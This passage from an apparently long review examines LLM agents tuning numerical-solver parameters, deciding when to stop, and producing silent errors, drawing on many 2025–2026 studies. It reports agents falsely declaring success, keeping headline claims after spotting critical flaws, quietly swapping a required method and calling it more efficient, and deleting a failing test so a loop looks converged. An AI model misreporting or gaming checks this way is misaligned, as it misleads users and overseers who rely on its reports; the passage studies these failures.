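| Time step | 57.3% | 73.8% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Tolerances | 59.4% | 76.5% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Solver-specific | 32.7% | 61.1% | 0.86 | 0.77 |

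The last group includes relaxation factors and the coefficients of limiters, which suppress false oscillations near shocks. Agents seldom guessed these values correctly, but when they did, the run used little more computation than necessary. With grid resolution, agents succeeded more often but used much more computation than they needed, because a very fine grid usually passes the accuracy test. They can't do the same with a limiter coefficient, because no value reliably gives an accurate result in exchange for more computation.

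Cao and colleagues also checked whether models that do well on one parameter do well on others of the same type. They found no significant correlation and concluded that training a model on simulators that need little compute is unlikely to help it with ones that need a lot. This evidence is indirect because they didn't train a model to test the conclusion, and each correlation rests on only 15 data points.

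### Examples help the first guess and hurt the search

Research groups keep logs of old runs, which an agent could use to help choose parameters. Cao and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a subset of the solvers. They included examples of earlier runs in the prompt, each listing the run's settings and whether it had converged.

| Examples in the prompt | First guess: solved | Repeated trials: solved |
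|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 64.1% |
| Same accuracy level, with costs | 63.8% | 53.2% |
| Same accuracy level, without costs | 73.4% | 53.1% |
| All accuracy levels | 75.4% | 46.3% |

Every set of examples improved the agent's first guess but made its search worse. Cao and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the agent stays close to the values it has seen and explores too little. The agents that relied too much on their OpenFOAM tutorials made a similar mistake.

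Anchoring doesn't fully explain the last row, where an agent with ten trials did much worse than an agent with one. The one-trial and ten-trial task sets differ slightly overall, but for the one-dimensional gas-flow solver they have the same parameters and the same number of tasks. On that solver, the success rate was 66.4% with one trial and 39.8% with ten. The instruction for the ten-trial agent to start from a fairly coarse value may be partly responsible. If the agent then explores too little, it could stop before reaching a value it would have chosen as a single guess.

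More reasoning did not reliably help either. At high accuracy, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased the success rate of first guesses from 48.0% to 58.6% but lowered that of repeated trials from 84.8% to 76.0%. Overall, Cao and colleagues found no significant effect.

One pair of answers suggests why. Asked for a Courant number for a shock-tube problem, GPT-5 chose 0.4 with minimal reasoning effort and 0.3 with high effort. With high effort, it correctly noted that the other settings reduced the method to first order, but it didn't use that fact to calculate a value. Both values were ordinary defaults.

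### Five ways to waste trials

Experts read the models' reasoning and the simulation logs, and found five recurring failures.

A convergence check can pass a run that has not converged. In one case, an agent had to choose the residual threshold at which a solver for steady heat conduction stops iterating. It chose 0.1, and the solver stopped after one iteration. The check repeated the run with a threshold ten times stricter, and the solver again stopped after one iteration. Because the two results were identical, the tool reported an error of zero and marked the run as converged. The agent accepted this, although the log showed the iteration count.

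**Blind exploration.** Another agent had to choose the grid spacing for the same solver, with an error limit of 0.0003. The grid-point counts in this table are calculated from the logged compute and iterations.

| Trial | Spacing | Grid points per side | Reported error | Cost, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.00494 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 21 | 0.001285 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 34 | 0.000856 | 4.63 |
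| 4 | 0.025 | 41 | 0.000307 | 9.54 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 42 | 0.000359 | 10.47 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 44 | 0.000548 | 12.53 |
| 7 | 0.0245 | 41 | 0.000308 | 9.54 |
| 8 | 0.0248 | 41 | 0.000307 | 9.54 |

The agent then stopped and stated that 0.000307 met the limit of 0.0003. The scan had settled on a spacing of 0.01.

"Blind" is a little harsh for the first half of this search, when a small step was worth trying. The first halving of the grid spacing cut the error by a factor of 3.8, and if that trend continued, the right spacing would be near 0.024. Another halving, to 0.0125, would have used 130 million units of compute, more than twice as much as all eight trials together. But the error rose at 0.024 and again at 0.023, probably because those spacings don't divide the box evenly and the coarse and fine grids don't line up. Despite this evidence that small steps weren't working, the agent kept the same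 approach and reran a grid of 41 by 41 points twice.

In EPOCH, an agent made a conservative choice of 1,000 simulated particles per cell for the sake of "statistical accuracy". The run passed, but 10 particles per cell would have been enough. The agent's choice took 200 times as much computation, so its efficiency was about 0.005.

In the two-dimensional flow problem mentioned above, the agent's first trial met the requirement using 2.7 million units of computation. But the agent misunderstood its instructions and kept doubling the resolution in search of an optimum until the check on its sixth trial failed. By then it had used 40.6 billion units, about 15,000 times as much.

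Models also show prior bias, defaulting to one familiar value. For the limiter coefficient beta, the reference value was 1.0 in 87% of the tasks, but Llama-3-70B chose 1.5 in all 134 of its cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it in 117.

The conservative strategy also causes trouble when the model makes only the first guess and a search program does the rest. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points but the amount of computation roughly doubled. In one case the model proposed a Courant number of 0.10 where 0.50 would have been enough, which took 13.8 times as much computation. The search only made the value finer, so it could not correct a first guess that was already too fine.

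### Scanning, bisection and Bayesian optimisation

Bisection is the textbook alternative when a parameter acts monotonically, so that every value finer than a successful one also succeeds. It tests the middle of the range, then continues in the coarser half if that value succeeds or the finer half if it fails. Each trial halves the interval, so ten trials narrow it by a factor of about 1,000. A choice among 20 values takes at most five trials.

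Free trial and error offers no such guarantee. In the blind exploration above, the last four trials ruled out almost nothing. But an agent can stop a bisection that rests on a false assumption, which the procedure alone can't do. Bisection could have gone wrong in that exploration too, because the logged errors did not fall steadily as the grid became finer.

Fewer trials also don't always use less compute. Suppose six grids range from 100 to 3,200 cells, each with twice as many cells as the one before, and take 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 units of compute to run. If 3,200 cells are needed, the scan runs all six grids and uses 1,365 units. Bisection runs only the grids with 400, 1,600 and 3,200 cells, but it still uses 1,296 units because the three runs it skips take little compute. If 200 cells are enough, the scan uses 5 units, while bisection uses 21 because it starts with the 400-cell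 grid.

This fits Cao and colleagues' measurements on monotonic parameters. Bisection succeeded in 97.8% of cases and the scan in 93.5%, and bisection used 1.08 times as much compute. They advise users to let the model call a search program rather than search by its own reasoning.

*Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) describes a harness for density functional theory that goes further in this direction. The agent chooses whether to raise the mesh cutoff, enlarge the basis set, sample more electron states or stop, but the code only lets it move upward through a fixed list of values. The code also calculates whether the run has converged. The agent therefore can't move back and forth between values as in the blind exploration, but it can still waste computing time refining the wrong parameter.

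Bayesian optimisation, a more flexible method, fits a curve with an uncertainty band to the trials so far, then picks the next value where a good result is likely or the uncertainty is large. Cao and colleagues gave it ten rounds, and it solved 74%, 69% and 63% of the tasks at low, medium and high accuracy. The five language models averaged 76%, 76% and 73%.

They report an "obvious advantage" in efficiency for the language models at low accuracy, with 2.13 against 1.05 for Bayesian optimisation. The main results, in which no model exceeds 0.86, are lower because they use geometric means. The 2.13 and 1.05 are plain averages over the 11 solvers, and steady heat conduction dominates both, with efficiencies of 16.81 for the language models and 6.13 for Bayesian optimisation. Without that solver, the averages are 0.66 and 0.55. A geometric mean over all 11 solvers gives 0.77 and 0.59.

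The language models' lead at low accuracy is therefore real but modest, and at high accuracy both methods score 0.71. Cao and colleagues attribute the lead to Bayesian optimisation's tendency to try extreme values early, because they are the most informative. One of these is the finest grid, which passes the test and ends the search, but uses a great deal of computation. A version that took each trial's computation into account might avoid this, so the result applies only to the standard method.

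### Several parameters at once

SimulCost varies one parameter at a time because scanning every combination of several parameters quickly takes too many runs. With 20 values per parameter, scanning one parameter takes 20 runs, and scanning three together takes 20³ = 8,000. Real cases usually have several parameters to set.

The parameters also interact. Suppose the grid contributes an error of 0.004, the time step contributes 0.010, and the limit on total error is 0.005. An agent that refines only the grid will never meet the limit, however fine the grid becomes. If the two errors have opposite signs, refining only one of them can increase the total error. A finer grid can also make the old time step unstable, as in the lid-driven cavity.

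The best value for one parameter can depend on the values of others. Multigrid methods speed up a solver by working on a series of coarser versions of the problem. *Online Autotuning of Algebraic Multigrid via Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the parameters that build this series from those that control each pass through it. The best choice for either group depends on the other, so the tuning program, which uses no language model, learns to set both while it solves a sequence of related systems.

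In density functional theory, the energy cutoff and the density of k-points both affect accuracy and computing time. For *TritonDFT*, Hu, Talit and colleagues (2026) ran more than 500 CPU-hours of tests on 68 materials to find reference settings that no other setting beats on both measures, using three error limits from 1 to 20 meV per atom. A researcher with one new material faces the same kind of testing on a smaller scale, and an agent that could guess good settings would avoid much of that work.

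SimulCost doesn't show how well current agents would do at any of this, because the newest of its five models, GPT-5, dates from August 2025 and much stronger models have appeared since. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on joint tuning, but neither involved grids or time steps.

*Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (Tirapongprasert and Ho, 2026) reports the more favourable result. Its agent, based on Claude Sonnet 5, adjusted 12 physical parameters of a simulated universe until the clustering of matter matched a target. Changing physical parameters is legitimate here because the task is to find their values. In 20 experiments, the agent needed a median of 8.5 simulations, compared with 17.5 for Bayesian optimisation.

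Unlike its competitor, the agent could read a guide that listed which parameter to change for each kind of mismatch, and it could run a fast approximate program as often as it liked without penalty. Tirapongprasert and Ho have not yet tested how much each contributed. The comparison shows what an agent can do with written expert knowledge, but not that it searches better than its competitor.

The agent usually changed only two to five of the 12 parameters. That was enough because different combinations can produce the same clustering. For the same reason, some parameters ended up further from their true values than they started, so a good match to the target doesn't mean the agent has found the right parameters.

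In the other study, classical optimisers performed better. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tuned 14 settings for training a small language model. Each method had 24 hours, enough for about 300 trials or more. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Best score, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Starting settings | about 0.991 |
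| Language model (Qwen3.5-27B) choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| CMA-ES, a classical method | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

The language model that chose the 14 settings directly barely improved on its starting point and did worse than random search. It changed the settings in very small steps, like the agent that got stuck near a spacing of 0.025. Two other methods based on the same model explored more widely but did not learn which settings to avoid. Although they saw the full history of trials, 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, compared with 56% for random search.

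Claude Opus 4.6 did far better when it could edit the code, and the gap between it and the best classical method was then smaller than the spread between runs. The method that combined CMA-ES with a language model did best. CMA-ES keeps a running estimate of where good settings lie and how they vary together, and the language model sees this estimate and proposes the settings in 30% of the trials. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) also credits CMA-ES with finding unusual settings that a language model would not have proposed.

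The two studies are compatible. A model's prior knowledge helps most when each trial takes a lot of compute and only about ten are possible. Over hundreds of trials, keeping careful track of earlier results matters more, and a classical optimiser does that with very little compute. Most solver runs in research are closer to the first case, but a direct test of whether a model does better there would need to use numerical parameters and a current model, and give the model and the optimiser the same background information.

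### Choosing between explicit and implicit solvers

Some tuning decisions involve choosing the numerical method. The tutorial *Modeling of Molecular Communication Channels* (2026) gives the usual rule for equations that describe change over time. Explicit methods suit non-stiff systems because each step takes little computation, while implicit methods suit stiff systems because their steps don't have to be short enough to resolve the fastest process.

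The solution of y′ = −1000 (y − cos t) soon follows the slow cosine. The simplest explicit method multiplies any deviation from that solution by 1 − 1000h in each step of length h. The deviation grows if h exceeds 0.002, so simulating ten seconds takes at least 5,000 steps. The simplest implicit method multiplies the deviation by 1/(1 + 1000h), which is always below 1, so it can use steps of 0.1 and finish in 100 steps.

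In *SciML Agents*, Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can tell which kind of solver an equation needs. They wrote equations that look stiff because of large coefficients but are not stiff once simplified, so the right answer is always an explicit solver. For example, in y′ = (10,000 sin(t + π/2) − 10,000 cos t − 2) y, the two large terms cancel and leave y′ = −2y.

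With a basic prompt, GPT-4.1 gave that answer for 21.7% of the equations with trigonometric functions, 76.4% of those with inverse functions and 92.6% of the algebraic ones. With a guided prompt that included an instruction to simplify first and rules of thumb for stiffness, it scored 100% on all three sets. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 100% even with the basic prompt when it could reason before answering.

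A model that always recommends an explicit solver would also score 100% on this test, so a fair test would include equations that really are stiff. Some of the equations may also be wrong. Gaonkar and colleagues illustrate the cancellations with the claim that sin(t + π/2) + cos t is zero, but it equals 2 cos t. If the test set contains the same error, some of its supposedly non-stiff equations are stiff.

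The rules of thumb in the guided prompt are also rough. They treat a system as non-stiff if its eigenvalues, which measure how fast disturbances decay, are above −100. But stiffness depends on the length of the simulation too. With an eigenvalue of −50, the simplest explicit method needs steps below 0.04 seconds, which is fine for a one-second simulation but means more than 25,000 steps for a slow process that lasts 1,000 seconds.

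A second test is closer to real work. It has 1,000 short problem descriptions, such as a capacitor discharging through a resistor, and the model has to derive the equation and write Python code that solves it. Gaonkar and colleagues trained small models on 900 of these problems and tested them on the other 100. The very small Qwen3-0.6B accurately solved 17 of the 100 before training and 85 after. Larger recent models came close to 100% with careful prompting alone.

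This test measures whether the code runs and whether the error is below 1%, but not how much computation it uses. The Python solvers adjust their own step length, so an explicit solver can often solve a stiff equation accurately by taking a huge number of tiny steps. A poor choice of solver would then pass the test. All the problems have exact solutions that a computer algebra program can find, which excludes most equations that people need a numerical solver for.

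Chen and Yin gave their agents harder problems, stiff equations from systems biology with up to 77 variables and an error limit of 10⁻⁴. Adding methods from the literature made the agents' solvers both more accurate and faster, so the first versions had not traded accuracy for speed.

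## Why do loops stop too early or run too long?

An agent that tunes a parameter has to decide when the answer is good enough, and an agent that repairs a run has to decide when the repair is finished. A closed loop contains three separate stopping decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it | Usual basis | If it comes too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the iteration | The solver | The residual is below the tolerance | The algebraic equations are still unsolved |
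| Accept the accuracy | The agent | A finer grid or shorter time step barely changes the answer | The discretisation error is still too large |
| Declare the task complete | The agent | Its own reading of the request and the results | Part of the task is missing or wrong |

One stopping decision can be right and the next one wrong. In the lid-driven cavity, the solver may stop iterating at the right point, but on a grid that is too coarse. The agent may then refine the grid until the velocities are accurate, but declare the task complete after running only one of the five lid speeds the user asked for.

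Often, the model's own claim is the only sign that a task is complete. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys 17 widely used agent frameworks to find where the stop signal comes from. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, for instance, a run ends when the model produces text of the required type without calling a tool. Frameworks also limit the number of turns, but the survey treats this limit only as a backstop, because reaching it is not evidence that the task is complete.

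### A small change can hide a large error

An agent can judge accuracy as SimulCost's reference scan does, by refining the grid until the answer changes by less than a tolerance. Suppose the exact answer is 1 and the solver returns 1 plus the square root of the spacing:

| Spacing | Computed value | Change from previous grid | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.141 | – | 0.141 |
| 0.01 | 1.100 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
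| 0.005 | 1.071 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The agent stops at a spacing of 0.005 because the last change, 0.029, is below the tolerance of 0.03. This is false convergence, since the remaining error is 0.071, more than twice the tolerance.

The general relation takes two lines. If the error is a constant C times the spacing h to the power p (the order of the method), and the coarser grid has spacing rh, then the two errors are C rᵖ hᵖ and C hᵖ. The change between the grids is the difference, C hᵖ (rᵖ − 1), so

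remaining error = change / (rᵖ − 1).

When the agent halves the spacing, r is 2. For a second-order method, the remaining error is then a third of the change, so the simple stopping rule is safe. For a first-order method, the remaining error equals the change. In the example above, p is 1/2, so the remaining error is 0.029 / 0.414 = 0.071.

Small refinements make the rule less reliable. If an agent reduces the spacing by a factor of only 1.1, the remaining error of a second-order method is almost five times the change. An agent that refines in small steps can make almost any answer look converged. In the extreme case, the two runs are identical and the change is zero, as in one of the SimulCost tasks.

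The theoretical order of a method isn't a safe value for p because it assumes a smooth solution. Near a crack tip or a sharp corner, the actual order can be much lower. The agent can estimate it by using a third grid, as in the supersonic inlet example. Here the two changes between successive grids have a ratio of 1.41, so p is 1/2 and the agent has to continue. The estimate is reliable only if all three grids are fine enough for a single power of the grid spacing to dominate the error.

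Continuing may not be practical, though. To reduce the error in this example to 0.01, the agent would need a spacing of 0.0001, which is 50 times finer. In two dimensions, with a time step that shrinks in proportion, that takes 125,000 times as much computation. The agent would do better to extrapolate, use a method suited to the corner, or report the larger error.

### Building a Boltzmann solver over several days

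Judging accuracy and completion gets harder as the task gets longer. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026), published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes a project lasting a few days in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a cosmological Boltzmann solver. Such a program follows light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe and predicts the statistical properties of the cosmic microwave background. The new version also had to be differentiable, meaning it computes how its results respond to each input, which makes fitting it to data much faster.

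The target was agreement to within 0.1% with CLASS, an established solver. Mishra-Sharma chose this figure because CLASS and its main alternative, CAMB, typically agree to about that level. The agent could run CLASS at any time, so it had a reference answer to check against, which an agent working on a new problem usually lacks.

Mishra-Sharma warns that models on long tasks sometimes find an excuse to stop before they have finished, such as "It's getting late, let's pick back up again tomorrow?" Mishra-Sharma suggests a "Ralph loop", in which the harness sends the agent back to work when it claims to be done and asks whether it really is. A sample command repeats this up to 20 times, until the agent guarantees 0.1% accuracy across the entire parameter range. The loop doesn't measure the accuracy, so the guarantee is only the agent's own claim.

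For a while, the agent compared its solver with CLASS at only one set of cosmological parameters, so it could miss errors that appear only at other values. For instance, a faulty term proportional to the curvature of space has no effect if the test universe is flat. The agent also confused conventions for describing perturbations and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once.

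The finished solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its various outputs, a looser standard than the 0.1% target. Mishra-Sharma adds that the solver isn't accurate enough in every regime and isn't ready for production use. The project still did in days what might have taken researchers months or years. But this is a single case, reported by a researcher at the company that makes the model. Nobody repeated the run without the repeated question, so we don't know how much that question contributed.

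### What asking again can fix

Asking an agent again whether it has finished helps if it already has evidence that work remains, such as a failing test or an output it has not yet written. Asking adds no new evidence, so an agent that tests at only one parameter point can truthfully answer 20 times that all its tests pass.

The clearest gains from telling agents to continue come from tasks with a score. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 or 24 hours to speed up or improve software for training and running AI models. When an agent tried to finish early, the harness told it to continue. In three selected runs, agents that had declared their work complete then raised their scores by a further 7%, 14% and 25%. Because these runs were selected, they show that asking again can help, but not how often it does. The agents could also submit each change for a score, which most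 solver tasks don't provide.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied early stopping on a larger scale, in 665 runs on 36 research-engineering tasks. Agents ended 66% of the runs themselves, after a median of 32% of the allowed time, and in 87% of those runs they finished by claiming the task was complete. They tended to stop right after submitting work, although only 26% of these last submissions improved on their best score, compared with 47% of their other submissions.

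Many of these runs probably could have scored higher. Zheng and colleagues compared each one with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. The runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average. This comparison is indirect because nobody asked the stopped agents to continue.

An agent may also know about a problem and submit anyway. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks and had the agent review its own report at the end of each run. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw and left its conclusion unchanged. In one run, the agent found that a simple model forecast heating and cooling demand 22.4% more accurately than a neural network. It wrote in its review that the network was almost certainly broken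 and called the finding "uninterpretable", but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

The 82.5% figure is approximate because another agent labelled the runs. Its labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 50, but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in this group of labels than in the others. If the figure is roughly right, asking such an agent whether it is done would often produce another correct diagnosis but no correction. Fei and colleagues suggest the harness could refuse the report until either the result or the claim changes, but they did not test this.

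*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests a related rule, which lets an agent finish only if it has evidence for its claim. Agents started from deliberately incomplete work. They stopped without such evidence in 40 of 66 runs under an ordinary controller, and in none under the stricter rule. The study used synthetic tools. A strict rule can also keep an agent working on a task it has already completed.

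### Declaring success after changing the task

An agent can also finish a task by making it easier. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents carry out machine-learning research from first idea to finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code ran the experiments with Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. All three models are from 2025. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted at a conference for AI-written research.

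In one failed attempt, the plan was to train a planning method that searches a tree of possible futures. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, and the computing platform cut off long runs. The agent replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method without looking for a way around the time limit, and described the change as a more efficient strategy. A separate evaluation later found that the method's name no longer matched the code.

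Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. They found that the coding agent often treated a long running time as an error to fix. This would be a serious problem with solvers, because an accurate simulation can take hours. An agent with the same habit could get a run to finish by coarsening the grid, shortening the simulated time or switching to a cruder model.

Another attempt ended with a false claim of success. The agent reported that it had validated its hypothesis because the new method matched the baseline. But the training program had passed zeros in place of the real rewards, and the baseline performed 95% below published results. The match was weak evidence because the same fault could have affected both results.

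Trehan and Chopra attribute such claims partly to the evaluator's reliance on summary reports that the coding agent had written during the experiment, which emphasised the positive signs. They recommend evaluating the raw logs and data. They observed these failures in only four projects and did not count them or test their remedies separately, so the study shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

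### Working on after the answer is right

Some agents run too long. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) recorded the state of the code after every step agents took to fix software bugs, and tested each version afterwards. In the main tests, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. In all the settings analysed in detail, about half or more of these extra steps were checks.

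Much of that checking may be reasonable, because the agents could not see the final tests and so did not know that they had succeeded. Similarly, an agent running a simulation may get the right answer on its first grid, but it has no grounds for believing that answer until it repeats the run on a finer grid. However, in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, later edits broke it and the agent submitted a wrong one.

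Asking the agent whether it is done is also of little use. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) asked a coding agent whether it would submit now, just after the agent's own test had passed. The agent agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, but in 61% to 72% of the cases where it chose to continue, its code already passed the hidden tests.

Agents can also spend their remaining time on the wrong part of a task. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that had to recover physical parameters from the solutions of six sets of equations and was scored on its average over the six. A score of −12.1 on a problem about flow through porous material pulled the average down to −2.03. The agent identified this problem as the cause and tried once to improve the score. When that failed, it returned to a problem on which it already beat the reference and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which lifted the average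 by only 0.07. Raising the worst score by one point would have lifted the average by 0.17.

### Dead ends and cycles

The most wasteful loops repeat the same repairs. Suppose an agent finds the cavity result on the 20 by 20 grid too inaccurate and refines the grid to 40 by 40 cells. With the old time step, the run becomes unstable. The agent attributes this to the new grid and returns to the old one, which is stable but still too inaccurate, so it refines the grid again. Each repair addresses only the latest failure. A shorter time step would keep the run stable on the finer grid, but the agent may only see that if it considers both failures together.

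Some harnesses make it hard for an agent to notice repeated failures. In *PFAgent* (2026), an agent for power-grid calculations, each new error replaces the previous one in the repair prompt. *AutoSOTA* (2026), a paper on a system that tries to improve published AI models, describes a common failure in which agents alternate between two broken approaches without noticing that both fail for the same reason.

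Trehan and Chopra saw a persistent case of this in a project that needed a software library for the card game Hanabi. The agent kept choosing an outdated version. When told to use another, it would hit an unrelated error, blame the new library and switch back. The agent had the right information in its instructions but followed a habit from training instead.

Without a limit, such loops can use a lot of resources. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) studies agents that write and repair software tests. Three of ten groups of tests never converged. In the worst sequence, 113 reports in a row each used all 16 retries, about 1,800 in total, without producing one test that ran. In another group, a test kept failing until it was deleted, which made the loop appear to converge. The agents could see only whether a test passed when they reran it, not whether a change had brought them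 closer to a solution.

A limit on rounds keeps a loop from running indefinitely but doesn't make the rounds useful, as the FoamBench agents that ran out of calls show. Starting over may not help either. When *EasyFoam* (2026) replaced targeted repair of one stage with a retry of the whole OpenFOAM case, the agent reran the full chain of programs without fixing the fault.

### Keeping a record of what failed

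The usual remedy is to store failed attempts where the agent will see them. Foam-Agent keeps a history of files, errors and patches, and *SPARC* (2026), an agent that simulates electrical circuits, keeps every program, patch and log. In the Boltzmann project, the agent kept a progress file, and Mishra-Sharma recommends noting in it why an approach failed. One sample entry says that an explicit method was replaced with a named implicit one because the equations were too stiff. Without such notes, the agent is likely to try the explicit method again in a later session.

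Millison, Sleeman and colleagues (2026), in *State Machine Structured Agents for Physical Science Reasoning*, compared two agents that had the same tools and prompts but kept track of their work differently. Both used a simplified ocean model to answer ten questions, such as how much extra fresh water would shut down the Atlantic overturning circulation. One agent passed its results from step to step as plain text. The other kept a structured state, with fixed fields for its goal, assumptions, results and errors, and updated it after every action.

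The agent without structured state often repeated configurations, even when the earlier results were still in its context. It timed out on two of the ten questions after 20 unsuccessful attempts. On the other eight, it used 87 simulations and never matched the answer from an oceanographer's systematic scan. The agent with structured state used 34 simulations on those eight and matched four. Over all ten, it used 42 simulations and matched five, while the scan used 208.

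This is good evidence that structure reduces repetition, but only moderate evidence that it improves answers. The study is small, and repeated runs of the better agent were sometimes far off. Some of the savings may also come from stopping too early. For example, one question was whether raising or lowering a mixing coefficient would change the circulation sooner. The agent ran two simulations and chose raising it, while the scan ran 29 and found that lowering it would.

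Records also need upkeep. Trehan and Chopra had their agent write a log after each session. The logs helped it remember earlier decisions, but the growing number of files became a problem. *AutoSOTA* reduces each error to a short signature and has the agent look up a known repair before trying a new one.

The harness can also use a record to detect a stall. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) proposes that a repair loop should stop and call a person if the number of violations has not fallen for three rounds. This rule suits errors that a program can count, but a lack of progress is a poor reason to abandon a search for a better result. In *Infrathon*, 51 of 150 runs went at least a quarter of their time without a new best score and then set one, although the gain was above 1% in only 29 of them. When Zheng and colleagues replayed their recorded runs, a rule that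 also restarted stalled runs did 4.6 points worse than one that restarted only when the agent quit.

The distance between a run's best score and the level other runs had reached on the same task was a better guide. A long time without improvement made the next one less likely to come soon, but this distance predicted its size. For a solver, the nearest equivalent is the gap between the estimated error and the required accuracy. An agent whose estimated error is ten times too large has reason to continue even if its last three changes achieved nothing, provided it tries something new.

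The harness should also save the best result so far. In the same replays, submitting the last attempt rather than the best one after a series of restarts scored 7.7 points lower than a single run without restarts.

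## How do wrong results come out of runs that finish cleanly?

A silent error is a wrong result from a run that finished without an error message. On FoamBench, more runs finish than produce accurate fields. The difference reflects how common silent errors are, but doesn't explain how they arise. Several studies from 2026 examine the errors themselves.

The heated rod offers simple examples. An agent can report a wrong temperature after a clean run in at least four ways:

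| Mechanism | In the heated rod | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | The program insulates the ends of the rod instead of holding them at zero | Comparing the program with the problem, or with an independent program |
| Wrong input | The agent enters a diffusivity of 0.4 instead of 1 | Comparing the input with the request |
| Missing check | The grid is too coarse, and the agent never tries a finer one | A second run |
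| Altered output | The agent scales the temperatures until they match a curve it expects | Recomputing the reported numbers from the solver's files |

A missing check doesn't create an error, but it lets one through.

### An operator who works through the break

A factory simulation moves a model plant from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing its work, and records how many parts leave and how busy each machine and worker is. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026), agents used SimuLean, a simulator the two researchers designed for agents, to build such models from short descriptions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked without human help on 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to real production lines, and made 243 attempts in the main tests.

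The researchers ran each finished model 100 times and compared it with their own reference model. Throughput (parts per hour) and utilisation (the share of time a machine or worker is busy) had to agree within 5%, and queue contents and waiting times within 15%. By this standard, 207 models were valid. Six attempts hit the token limit. The other 30 produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers.

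| Mistake | Models | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stays busy during a break | 15 | Wrong model |
| The agent doubles a demand that was already doubled | 9 | Wrong input |
| The time unit is wrong | 3 | Wrong input |
| The agent adds a priority rule that the task doesn't contain | 2 | Wrong model |
| A forklift handles parts differently from the description | 1 | Wrong model |

In the task behind half of these errors, the agents stopped two stations for the operator's break but did not stop the operator. If a part was on a station when the break began, the simulator kept the operator assigned to it and counted the break as work. The operator's utilisation came out at 0.94 instead of 0.88, while throughput and queue contents were correct. Counting a half-hour break as work in an eight-hour shift would produce about this gap. A manager who relied on the figure might hire a second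 operator unnecessarily.

The two models made this mistake in 15 of their 18 attempts at the task, so taking the majority answer from several runs would have given the wrong number. A clearer request might have prevented the error. When Opus 5.5 solved the same task by writing a program with SimPy, a Python library, all three attempts were valid, but those instructions defined "busy" as working on a part.

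Nine more errors came from a misleading request. The agents were told that demand had doubled, but the model they received already included the increase, and all nine attempts doubled it again. Many people would have done the same. A person could have asked, but the agents worked in sessions where nobody could answer. They reported their assumptions, so a careful reader might have caught the mistake even though nothing in the model itself showed it.

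In two of the three models with a wrong time unit, the agent read minutes as hours. It still found the best way to divide the buffer space between the machines, but the throughput was 60 times too low.

### What automatic checks caught

SimuLean has a gate that builds each model, runs it briefly and rejects it if it stops with an error, stalls or locks up. The gate was on in 216 of the attempts and blocked none. To test it, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira planted 45 defects in correct models. The gate caught four, all missing connections that halted a production line. A model with a wrong capacity or routing rule still builds and runs.

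The researchers then wrote eight checks on how a model behaves. One flags workers who are busy while their station is stopped. Another applies Little's law, under which the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time each spends there. Together, the checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models.

This makes the checks look better than they are, because the researchers already knew the errors when they wrote the checks. The check on busy workers found all 15 break errors with no false alarms, but those errors were in effect one mistake repeated. The sixteenth flag was luck, because the short test run made the Little's law check fail on a model that happened to have the wrong time unit. On the 45 planted defects, the eight checks caught only 11, while comparison with the reference models caught 32.

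Only comparing the model with the request could have revealed the doubled demand, because a plant with twice the demand still conserves its parts and obeys Little's law.

### When the published model is wrong

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also gave Opus 5.5 the much larger job of rebuilding a published model of a workshop that welds parts of foundations for offshore wind turbines. Across six runs with SimuLean, the production time in the agent's models ranged from 4.86 to 5.12 working days per foundation. In each run, the agent found and fixed at least two of its own faults. Each final model was internally consistent, and nothing in the models explained the 5% spread.

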